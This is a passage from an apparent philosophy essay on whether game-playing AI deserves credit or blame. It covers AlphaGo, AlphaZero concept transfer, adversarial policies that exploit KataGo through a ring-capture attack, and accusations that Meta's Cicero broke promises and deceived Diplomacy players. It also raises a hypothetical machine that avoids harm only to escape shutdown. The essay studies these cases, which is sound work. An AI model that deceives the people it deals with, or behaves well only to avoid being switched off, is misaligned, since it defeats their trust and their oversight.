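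Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, makes a related point in the text accompanying the Barbican Centre's *Scene from AlphaGo Movie*. He writes that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, but a move is truly creative only if it is also effective. The beginner's move is both, so to praise the player as well as the move, we also need the move to come from an ability the player has. AlphaGo had such an ability, which is probably why it seems wrong to say that nobody deserves any credit for Move 37.

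How surprising a move is depends on what the audience expects, so it doesn't help to attribute the surprise to a property of the algorithm. The figure of 1 in 10,000 describes the habits of human players. A player who grew up studying AlphaGo's games might find Move 37 unremarkable, even though the same algorithm produced it. Google also gave odds of 1 in 10,000 for a move that Lee played in the one game he won.

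Some philosophers doubt that AlphaGo deserves credit even for skill. Karlan's *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence* starts from Gwen Bradford's theory that an achievement must be difficult and the person must bring it about competently, so climbing Everest is an achievement but taking a helicopter to the top is not. Karlan argues that playing Go well was not difficult for AlphaGo in any obvious sense, because such a program can play millions of games in the time a person needs for tens or hundreds. On many accounts it also lacks the beliefs and desires needed to act on reasons. He concludes that it is unclear whether AlphaGo achieves anything when it plays.

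The argument about competence depends on what competence is. Bradford thinks it is having enough justified true beliefs about what one is doing. Karlan prefers to define it by the agent's capacities and dispositions, and AlphaGo plainly had the capacity to find strong moves. The argument about difficulty is a good reason to be less impressed, but something done easily can still be done well, as when a pianist finds a hard piece easy.

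Lee's word "creative" may be partly right too. Karlan mentions Halina's argument that programs of this kind have some of the abilities we associate with creativity, such as building and evaluating possible scenarios, but lack others, such as applying those abilities in many domains.

So we can admire the move, credit AlphaGo with the skill that produced it and credit the engineers with building AlphaGo, much as Dennett credited Deep Blue with its win and congratulated its designers separately. This gives Hussain somebody to praise, but none of it is moral praise. For Shoemaker, the moral praise that goes with accountability is gratitude for someone's regard. Lee said that Move 37 made him think about Go in a new light, and he may well have been glad of it. He would have had reason to thank a friend who showed him the move to help him, but AlphaGo had no such purpose, so he had no reason to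 thank it.

Even if there were nobody else to praise, the program would no more deserve moral praise by default than List's hurricane deserves blame.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

A person who plays a brilliant move can usually say something about why it is good, but AlphaGo could supply only moves and numbers. *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, discusses a later version that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. The post argues that all of the machine's knowledge was implicit, that the machine could not communicate it, and that people could extract it only by playing against the machine.

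Later research has shown that people can learn more than this from such systems. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned both chess and Go through self-play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found patterns inside it that corresponded closely to human chess concepts, although it had not trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have. They give Move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

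Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The researchers took chess positions and compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. Each position in these lines produces a pattern of activity in the network, which one can write as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for another list of numbers, v, that gave the preferred line at least as high a score as the inferior ones at every step:

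v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(inferior)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. If the preferred line seemed to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Of the lists that met the condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves out irrelevant detail. Each list chosen this way was a candidate concept.

For each candidate concept, the researchers took a less trained version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than it did after training on random positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because patterns in human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns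 in AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, tried to learn the remaining concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank them by name in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the paper. Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without any name or explanation for the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

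Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better game, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not advanced. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained that the advanced pawn would also help White open an attack.

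Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves, though the researchers think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. They compared the computer student with one that had studied random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters, so it is hard to know how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from learning particular concepts.

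Even so, the grandmasters got more out of AlphaZero than Kasparov could have got from Deep Blue's printouts. They seem to have learned something general enough to use in new positions. The concepts also came from inside the network, so they may capture something its choices depended on. The earlier version of the paper provides some evidence for this. When the researchers artificially strengthened the pattern for a known chess theme, the network could get better at puzzles on that theme. However, they did this with themes that people had already named, so it does not show that the new concepts work the same way.

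The researchers extracted the concepts from AlphaZero and the grandmasters worked out what the moves were for, but AlphaZero offered no rationale. The method does not produce written descriptions of the concepts, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may be incomplete. A vet can work out why a dog keeps scratching at a door without the dog having answered a question.

Being answerable does not require putting a reason into words, though. Fan Hui admitted that players did not know why the fifth-line move was bad, and on Hubbs's account someone can be answerable without having an answer. But Fan Hui can understand a challenge to his opinion of a move, look for a reason and think again if he cannot find one, and he did change his opinion of Move 37.

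AlphaZero cannot respond to criticism in this way. Schut and colleagues suggest that future participants could try their own moves against it to find out why it had rejected them. This would make the lessons more useful, but AlphaZero would still be responding to threats on the board with chess moves, not to the question of whether it ought to have played as it did.

### Could a machine have a morality of its own?

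AlphaGo has also become a model for how a machine might acquire a morality. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks what it would take for an AI system to have its own ethics rather than one its designers gave it. Lu's answer is that the system must be able to work out moral principles for itself, intend to do what is right based on those principles, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies.

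To support these conditions, Lu compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo. People attributed Deep Blue's victory to its enormous search and the scoring function its designers had written, and did not think it understood chess. AlphaGo developed new strategies by learning, and professional players began to study and adopt them, so many people found it natural to say that AlphaGo had insight into Go.

Lu thinks people could have similar grounds for saying that a machine had its own morality. A system that applied fixed moral rules would be like Deep Blue, because it would be conforming to somebody else's morality. But if a system dealt with new cases in original ways, developed principles nobody had supplied and influenced people who learned from it, Lu thinks the best explanation would be that the morality was the system's own, whether or not it was conscious. Lu does not treat the analogy as proof,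 and leaves open whether such a system would be morally responsible.

The AlphaZero study gives Lu some support, because it suggests that even the best players can learn from a program that taught itself. But AlphaGo and Deep Blue were less different than the analogy implies. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, and it searched ahead as Deep Blue did. Deep Blue could also surprise experts, as its bishop move surprised Kasparov.

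A more serious problem is that AlphaGo learned only how to win. As Dean points out, Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing. AlphaGo found original ways to win, but like Deep Blue, it could not question that goal. Lu argues that military drones that learn in simulated combat to avoid killing medics are not capable of moral reflection, because the training only reinforces ways of earning more reward. A machine that learned ethics the way AlphaGo learned Go would fail Lu's third condition for the same reason.

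Go also has a test of success that morality lacks. Fan Hui at first thought Move 37 was bad, but AlphaGo went on to win the game without being able to justify anything. If a machine reached a moral verdict that struck thoughtful people as plainly wrong, no final score could show that it had been right. They would have to ask for its reasons and see how it dealt with objections. Lu accepts that people attribute morality to one another based on behaviour, responsiveness to reasons and the ability to justify and revise one's views in conversation.

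## AlphaGo's lost game and what makes an error blameworthy

On 13 March 2016, AlphaGo played a move that, unlike Move 37 three days earlier, really was a mistake, and it lost the fourth game to Lee Sedol as a result. It would be odd to blame AlphaGo for the move as we blame a careless driver for a crash, though the driver may also have made only one small error. It takes some work to explain why only some errors wrong people.

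### Move 78 and the reply

Lee had already lost the match by losing the first three games. In game four he took territory early, let AlphaGo build up a large area of influence, and then invaded it. According to Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016), the American commentator Michael Redmond thought Lee had been trying this without success since game two. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Then, on move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones. Redmond called the move "really brilliant", and AlphaGo answered it badly on move 79.

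During the game, Demis Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo*. He then corrected himself, saying that the mistake had come on move 79 but AlphaGo "only came to that realisation on around move 87", as quoted in Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* (2016). In a third message, quoted in NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant "just ... the output of #AlphaGo value net." That network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning had been around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87, after AlphaGo had made three more moves.

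Hassabis's explanation works well for "thought". If we say that AlphaGo thought it was winning, we can predict that it will play like a player who is ahead, and the prediction comes true because of the 70% estimate. The explanation works less well for "realisation", because a person who realises her mistake sees which earlier move was wrong. The value network rated only the current position, so when its estimate dropped at move 87, the program could not trace the trouble back to move 79 as Hassabis could.

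AlphaGo had probably not searched the wedge, move 78, in much depth before Lee played it. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Go forum contributor Uberdude recalls Hassabis saying in an interview that the program gave the move less than a 1 in 10,000 chance, and infers that few of the lines of play it searched would have included the move. Yet there was a good answer. After going over the game, Redmond became convinced that the wedge didn't work. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by the online analysis service AI Sensei, reports that a later program, KataGo, would have kept a comfortable lead.

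Once its estimated chance of winning had fallen, AlphaGo began to play strangely. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf (2016) points to moves 87 and 161, which made threats that Lee could easily refute and lost AlphaGo points or later opportunities. He connects these moves with the goal AlphaGo's designers had given it. If only winning counts, a program that is behind loses nothing by throwing away points, and a threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it may look as good as any other move. Kierulf calls the result "kyu-level petulance" (kyu grades are for weaker players). In a human player, petulance would be a fault of character, because it shows how she takes losing. But AlphaGo chose these moves by the same procedure that had produced Move 37. It resigned after 180 moves because its designers had set it to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%.

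David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, had predicted that it might lose a game because of "holes" in its play that showed up in about one game in five, according to Hsu (2020). After the loss, he still cancelled the next day's activities so that the DeepMind team could find out what had gone wrong, as IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports. They went over the key positions with Redmond that evening and again at breakfast, without involving AlphaGo.

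### Beating KataGo by playing badly

KataGo could handle Lee's wedge, but it had a stranger weakness. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo had learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. The researchers instead trained an attacking program against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker learned only from its own side of each game, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

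The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers stopped this with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker against the protected version. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

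When KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker lost even to amateurs.

People could use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without a computer's help. The method worked even when the researcher gave KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone.

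In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that a small share of games started from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against a repaired version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three repairs more thoroughly. The first was Wu's, which by then had been running for over a year. The second was a nine-round contest in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was a new Go program trained with a different kind of neural network, in case the old kind was causing the problem. When examining 65,536 positions per move, the three programs lost 56%, 42% and 78% of their games,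 respectively, to newly trained attackers.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. The differences were slight to human players, and none made the attack much harder to defend against. In one new attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones in a sequence that apparently depended on capturing one back. It could not do so because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's training had included that rule, and its network received a signal marking the moves the rule forbade.

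Tseng and colleagues found it easy to protect a program against any attack they already knew about. But as of mid-2024, none of the three repairs had produced a program that reliably avoided losing through blunders a human would not make. The team suggests training against a much wider range of attacks, or letting the program update itself during an attack.

### Fleig-Goldstein's theory of commitment

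KataGo played superbly on average but failed in ways that would embarrass a beginner. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that the reasons behind a mistake matter more than the mistake itself. He holds that a system can be responsible only if it has a normative commitment to the relevant standard. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he takes this to mean being prepared to criticise oneself or accept criticism after falling short, and to try to do better. A tendency to behave in a certain way isn't enough, and neither is a tendency to acquire such a tendency. For example, someone who could easily get hooked on social media may not think that she ought to be scrolling.

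An agent may keep or break a norm, with or without a commitment to it, which gives four cases:

| | Keeps the norm | Breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed to it** | A moral agent who deserves praise | Accountable and, on the face of it, blameworthy |
| **Not committed to it** | Merely conforms and deserves no praise | Incompetent and not accountable |

Obeying a norm is not necessary for responsibility, since otherwise nobody could be responsible for breaking one. It is not sufficient either, because the good behaviour has to come from the agent in the right way. For example, a car that cannot go faster than 20 miles an hour never breaks the speed limit in town, but it deserves no praise for that.

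We could more easily find out whether a machine had a commitment if we could read its beliefs about what it ought to do, but Fleig-Goldstein thinks this will be infeasible for the foreseeable future. Methods for detecting beliefs inside language models have failed, for example, when researchers put the word "not" into a sentence. He instead proposes a behavioural test that is more demanding than checking whether the system follows the rule.

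The test begins with an idea from cognitive science called resource-rationality. We ask whether a system is using the best strategy open to anything with its limits, given its goal and surroundings, rather than comparing it with a perfect performer. The limits might include its memory, the time available or how hungry it is. Almost anything does as well as it can if we count enough of its features as limits, so passing tells us little until we change a limit and see what happens.

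A chess program that can look five moves ahead may have a good rule of thumb for choosing among the positions it sees. If someone lets it look fifty moves ahead, a different rule may work better. If so, a program that keeps the old rule is no longer doing as well as its limits allow, while one that finds the better rule shows what Fleig-Goldstein calls meta-reflection. We can also test for meta-reflection by taking resources away and seeing whether the system finds a strategy that needs fewer of them or breaks down. The change must make the task easier or harder, as giving a student less time for an exam does, so printing the questions on blue paper would not count. If the student's mark stays the same with less time, we need signs that she had to work differently to keep it up.

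Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection towards a goal is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment to it. A system that kept adapting whatever anyone did to its limits would have an absolute commitment. He thinks many people have a few of these, such as never harming a child. Most commitments give way somewhere, and he uses the places where they give way to compare their strength. If F(A) is the set of limits under which A fails to adapt, then A is more strongly committed than B when

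F(A) ⊊ F(B)

A is more committed than B when everything that defeats A's commitment also defeats B's, and something else defeats B's as well. Suppose one vegan eats meat only when she is starving, and another eats it either when he is starving or to avoid offending a host. She is more committed than he is. But if he would eat meat only to avoid offending a host, neither set of defeaters contains the other, and the theory does not rank them.

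Two vegans might both eat meat on a desert island, one because she lacks the willpower to refuse what she thinks is wrong, and the other because her principle makes an exception for survival. With more self-control, the first might refuse the meat, but the second would still eat it because she hadn't failed at anything.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks some language models already have weak commitments. GPT-3, an early model, might agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if a user insisted, but its successor, GPT-4, kept answering 6. He counts this as a limited commitment to norms of rationality because GPT-4 gave the right answer even when misleading information made that harder.

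### Testing the players

Lee's wedge exposed one of AlphaGo's limits but did not change them, because surprising moves are part of Go. Fleig-Goldstein's test would require changing those limits, for example by halving the program's search time. AlphaGo might pass a very modest version of the test, because its search already shifted effort towards lines that were turning out well and would still have produced a move if stopped early. But it had only this one way of choosing moves. A good player who falls behind looks for complications that her opponent might get wrong. AlphaGo instead made threats that Lee could easily answer, and it was still making them at move 161.

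AlphaGo's successor seems to have done better. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, Silver says his team collected 100 positions in which the program had "delusions", or persistent errors in judging who was ahead. By the end of its training, AlphaZero judged all of them correctly, without being specifically trained on them. Silver describes this kind of learning as recognising gaps in one's own knowledge and getting the chance to correct them, which sounds much like trying to do better after falling short.

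AlphaZero, however, had not lost to Lee. Silver's team started its training from random numbers, and when they repeated the training, AlphaZero corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. When Fleig-Goldstein tests language models, he sets aside their training, which he compares to human evolution and development, and asks what the finished system can do. By that standard, AlphaZero's training is more like human development than learning from a defeat.

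The experiments on KataGo come closer to the test he has in mind. The researchers relaxed a limit greatly by raising its search from 4,096 positions per move to ten million, about 2,400 times as many. KataGo improved, but it still lost nearly three in four games to an opponent that amateurs could beat. A program with that much search could have used a far better strategy, since people can easily explain the defence to novices. KataGo also used the same network from its first game against the attacker to its last, so it could not learn from its defeats. In fairness, the researchers had fixed the network, and nobody could have explained the problem to KataGo in words, but this still means that it could not accept criticism.

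By comparison, a professional reviewing a game she has lost might find something like what Fan Hui describes in *Game 5*, his commentary on the last game of the match. On move 79, Lee retreated to make a group of stones safe when he could have pushed out into the centre. Fan thinks Lee would have pushed out nine times out of ten, and attributes the retreat mainly to a sense of superiority after some unexpected gains. A professional who reached the same verdict on her own game would have learned that she relaxes when she believes she is ahead. She could then make a habit of rechecking her moves whenever she felt pleased with her position, and choose simpler plans when she was short of time.

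She might also seek out difficulty. After winning game four as White, Lee asked to play Black in game five to show that he could win that way too.

### What makes a commitment moral

The professional's commitment to playing well is not a moral one. Fleig-Goldstein explicitly says that a system can have a normative commitment to winning at chess. The chess player who ignores the kidnapper to take the title keeps that commitment even when a stranger's life is threatened. By Fleig-Goldstein's measure the commitment is very strong, and we object to it precisely because it is so strong.

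He does require a responsible agent to be committed to the norms relevant to what it is doing, such as traffic laws for a self-driving car. Being true to her own standards therefore does not excuse the chess player. But the requirement leaves open what makes some of the relevant norms moral. Moral norms differ from others partly in who can complain when somebody breaks them. If the chess player plays carelessly and loses, she may be disappointed in herself, but if she wins and the hostage dies, his family can say that she owed him something. A moral commitment involves holding oneself to what one owes other people and taking their complaints seriously for that reason.

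The test does not look for this directly, because the experimenter picks the goal and measures how well the system pursues it. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that someone who recycles only to look virtuous, as part of a plan to deceive people, still has a commitment to recycling. The same would be true of a machine that avoided hurting people only so that its owners wouldn't switch it off. His method could help expose such a machine, since we could remove that threat and see whether it was still careful. If it was, we would know more about what it was committed to, but we still wouldn't know whether it thought it owed anybody that care.

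Adapting also probably doesn't show a willingness to accept criticism, which was part of the definition Fleig-Goldstein started from. A burglar who switches to houses without alarms after being caught has adapted well, but she may not think she should stop stealing. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting if it went to the bread box when it was empty and ordered more bread online. He would even allow that a stream finding its way around rocks shows a primitive form of meta-reflection. He regards these as much weaker versions of what we have, but a stream isn't self-critical at all.

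He considers a related objection, that committed agents must admit their failures. He replies that what agents do matters more than whether they apologise, and that engineers can train a language model to apologise endlessly. This seems right. His further claim that meta-reflection is the capacity to recognise an error as an error is harder to accept. His definition required only that the system keep performing as well as its limits allow, and a system could do that without judging that it had done anything wrong.

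His arithmetic example is more promising, because accepting criticism properly includes rejecting it when it is mistaken. If a system gives up an answer when someone shows it a real error, but keeps the answer when someone merely insists that it is wrong, it is distinguishing good criticism from bad. That is a start on reasons-responsiveness. No one could run this test on AlphaGo or KataGo, and passing it would show only that a system can respond properly to criticism of its arithmetic.

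### When an error wrongs someone

Suppose a surgeon is pleased with how a long operation has gone, so she skips the usual swab count before closing and leaves a swab inside the patient. Her lapse is much like the one Fan Hui saw in Lee's retreat, since both relaxed too early. Nobody had grounds to complain when Lee lost a chance in a game of Go, but the surgeon's patient does, because he was depending on her to be careful and she could easily have counted the swabs.

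This is negligence, which means failing to take the care we owe to people our carelessness could hurt. It does not require ill will, so a surgeon can be negligent toward a patient she is fond of. It also does not depend on the outcome. A surgeon who does everything properly has not wronged a patient who dies from an allergy that no test could have revealed, but one who skips the count has been careless with her patient's life even if she leaves nothing behind. A Go player can be negligent too. If she stays out drinking the night before a team final and then blunders, her teammates have a right to be angry.

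Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures by their cause, using the example of a driver who misses a change in the speed limit. If she had to watch another car that was overtaking dangerously, her failure is excusable. If she was upset about work, it is forgivable, by which he means that she is to blame and deserves a ticket but should keep her licence. If she was drunk, and does the same thing twice more, her failures undermine her competence and she should lose her licence. He suggests that the category depends mainly on whether the agent could reasonably have improved. That fits the surgeon well, because no surgeon can have a perfect memory, which is why hospitals count swabs, but every surgeon is able to count them.

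The last category causes trouble because Fleig-Goldstein says that an agent who has lost its competence is not morally accountable. The driver would then be to blame for speeding while upset, but exempt once she had driven drunk often enough. Likewise, a surgeon who kept skipping the count after several warnings would escape blame because she had failed to improve. Her hospital should stop her from operating, but her patients would have more reason to be angry with her. Fleig-Goldstein treats a persistent failure to improve as a lack of capacity, and would justify even severe sanctions as a way of excluding the person rather than as punishment she deserves. He invites others to work out how the incompetent differ from the irredeemably blameworthy. An obvious place to start is the difference between being unable to do better, as KataGo was when it kept falling for the ring attack, and not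 bothering to, like the surgeon who could count but doesn't.

AlphaGo's bad reply to the wedge wronged nobody. Lee said of his win that he "would not exchange this with anything in the world". Silver had known that the program had holes, but letting it play with them put no one in danger, so he wasn't negligent either. But if a program with holes like KataGo's controlled the dose of a drug, its estimate that all was well might stay above 99% until just before the patient collapsed, giving the nurses no useful warning. If the makers knew this and sold the program without safeguards, the patient could accuse them of negligence, just as he could accuse the surgeon. He could not sensibly accuse the program unless it could understand that someone was depending on it.

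## Cicero and deception inside the game of Diplomacy

A chess or Go program sends its opponent only moves, so none of the machines discussed so far could have lied to anyone. In the board game Diplomacy, players make promises to one another and often break them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a program built by Meta's research team, and other researchers soon accused the program of deceiving its opponents. Those opponents had chosen a game in which everybody expects some deception, so it isn't obvious that anyone had grounds to complain.

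Each of the seven players runs a European power in 1901 and tries to capture regions called supply centres. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. Two units of equal strength usually block each other, so a player who wants to advance needs a neighbour's unit to support the attack. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in the paper's supplement that no agreement is binding, so a player can promise support and then march into the territory her ally left undefended, a move known as a stab.

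### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Cicero had a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. The planner predicted what the other players would do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and looked for orders for Cicero that would do well in response. It also chose orders for the player Cicero was messaging, picking ones that would help Cicero from among those the player seemed likely to accept. Meta's team called these two sets of orders an intent, and the language model wrote a message to fit it. For example, if Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the message might ask Italy for support.

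The language model had learned from messages in about 40,000 online games between people. The messages didn't record what the players were planning, so the team trained another model to infer the plans, using only games in which players seemed to be truthful about their orders. Cicero's language model therefore learned to write messages that matched a plan rather than hid it. Filters then removed most of the nonsense, many of the messages that contradicted the plan, and messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as a warning to someone it was about to attack.

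Cicero made a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and played whichever plan it had at the end of the turn. In choosing its own orders, *a*, it maximised

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

Here u(a) is Cicero's estimate of its result from those orders, and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would give them after the same conversation. The team set λ, the weight on acting like a human, to 0.003. Suppose that 90 in 100 people who had made a promise would keep it, and 1 in 100 would launch a particular attack instead. The second term is then higher for keeping the promise by 0.003 × log 90, or about 0.0135. Cicero would attack if it estimated that doing so would improve its result by more than that.

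Cicero's promises therefore affected its moves only by changing its predictions of what other players would do and what a typical human would do in its place. Neither prediction represented the fact that Cicero had made a promise. In Fleig-Goldstein's terms, it had a tendency to keep promises but no commitment to keeping them. It also gave the conversation more weight when predicting other players' moves than when choosing its own.

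Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made it "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to.

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's designers, as saying that Cicero was designed never to backstab intentionally, but that "sometimes it changes its mind". His colleague Adam Lerer gave a practical reason for giving up on deception: Cicero was bad at judging the long-term harm a lie would do to it. The designers therefore chose honesty at least partly because it was good tactics.

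### The promise about the North Sea

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records that Meta had released and came to a very different view, calling Cicero "an expert liar". In their main example, Cicero, playing France, discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany, then told England that it would support England there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany to move in. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Cicero also told Germany that England thought Cicero was supporting England. By encouraging Germany to attack, Cicero acted against its promise, whatever orders it gave its own units.

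Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. But Cicero replanned after every message, so it could have intended to attack when it wrote to Germany, to help when it wrote to England, and to attack again a moment later. The LessWrong post admits this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception.

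The promise to England may also have been a simple mistake. Experts judged that about 93% of unfiltered messages fitted Cicero's plan, and in a test the relevant filter caught 65% of those that didn't, so a few in every hundred may have been wrong. Such an error could explain the promise, but not why Cicero then mentioned England's mistaken belief to Germany. To find out whether the promise was sincere by Meta's standard, one would have to look up the plan Cicero had when it wrote to England. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on Meta's team who had watched Cicero's plans during games, said in a Reddit question session, preserved under the name MetaAI_Official, that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident. SpaceDaily reported that when the news agency AFP asked Meta about the accusation the year after it appeared, Meta did not contest it but said that Cicero was purely a research project.

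A few striking examples don't show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 further games in which 69 human players knew that they were facing a machine. A program compared what each player had promised with the orders that followed. It found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, 1.2% of human messages to Cicero, and 1.5% of human messages to other humans. About half of the cases it flagged were false alarms, so the numbers are rough, but they are no evidence that Cicero was less reliable than a person. Yet the human players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from one another.

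Cicero does not seem to have owed its success to clever talk either. It won 20 of the 24 games, but only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade human players succeeded, compared with 21.1% of their attempts to persuade one another. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play each other, being able to send messages made little difference to how well a copy did.

### Changing a plan and making an insincere promise

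Wongkamjan and colleagues use a definition from earlier research on Diplomacy, in which lying means saying what you know to be false to try to deceive the listener. The computer scientist James Hendler concludes, in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?*, that a generative AI system cannot lie because it has no intentions. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than truth, whether or not the system literally has beliefs and goals. *AI Deception* (2025), another survey with the same main title as theirs, bases its definition on research into animal signals. Such definitions are useful for reducing harm but too broad for moral criticism, because they also cover animals that nobody would accuse of lying, such as a moth that misleads birds with false eyes on its wings.

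Hendler's argument doesn't settle the question for Cicero, which had a plan that shaped both its messages and its moves. When it arranged an attack with an ally, it took into account that the victim didn't know about the arrangement. This is much closer to an intention to deceive than anything in Deep Blue. But Cicero considered conversations only in terms of the orders that players were likely to give. It could predict that England would leave a region undefended without representing England as believing something false, so it is doubtful that Cicero could have set out to give England a false belief.

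Promises complicate matters because they concern the future. A promise is insincere if the person making it does not intend to keep it, but a sincere promise can still be broken. The players in the 2024 study marked their messages as true or false when they sent them. One human playing France agreed to keep out of Burgundy, marked this as true, and then moved there. If that mark was honest, the player broke a promise without lying.

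Changing one's mind isn't a complete defence. The LessWrong post compares two people who have each agreed to share a flat with a friend. The first has already taken another place and is avoiding an awkward conversation. The second wants to move in but then gets a dream job in a different town. She did not lie, but she should tell her friend at once, and if she keeps quiet for weeks while he turns down other flatmates, she is deceiving him too. Meta claims only that Cicero meant each message when it sent it. Cicero had no rule requiring it to warn England when the plan changed, and one of its filters could block the warning.

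Cicero's plans may also not have been stable enough to count as intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions differ from desires partly because we don't keep reconsidering them, which lets other people plan around us. Suppose a builder's receptionist truthfully tells each caller which day the diary gives for their job, but the builder rewrites the diary after every call. The receptionist hasn't lied, but callers can't rely on the dates they were given. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern's general point that honesty is "a system-level property, not a part-level property". So "largely honest" fairly described how Cicero wrote its messages but was misleading about what its allies could expect.

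### Agreeing to be deceived

Even if Cicero deceived England, England's player may have had no moral complaint, because he had agreed to play Diplomacy. Experienced players treat lying as a technique. *Repeating What You Never Heard*, Berch's article for a Diplomacy magazine, recommends lying about other people because lies about one's own plans are easy to suspect. Berch recalls wanting to "poison" relations between England and Germany in a game he played by post, and he plainly doesn't regard this as wrongdoing.

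Bernard Suits's 1978 book *The Grasshopper* helps explain why this is acceptable. Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules against this because she wants to play golf. In Diplomacy, one obstacle is that nobody has to keep an agreement. If a referee enforced every promise, cooperating would be much easier, but the players would no longer be playing the game they wanted to play.

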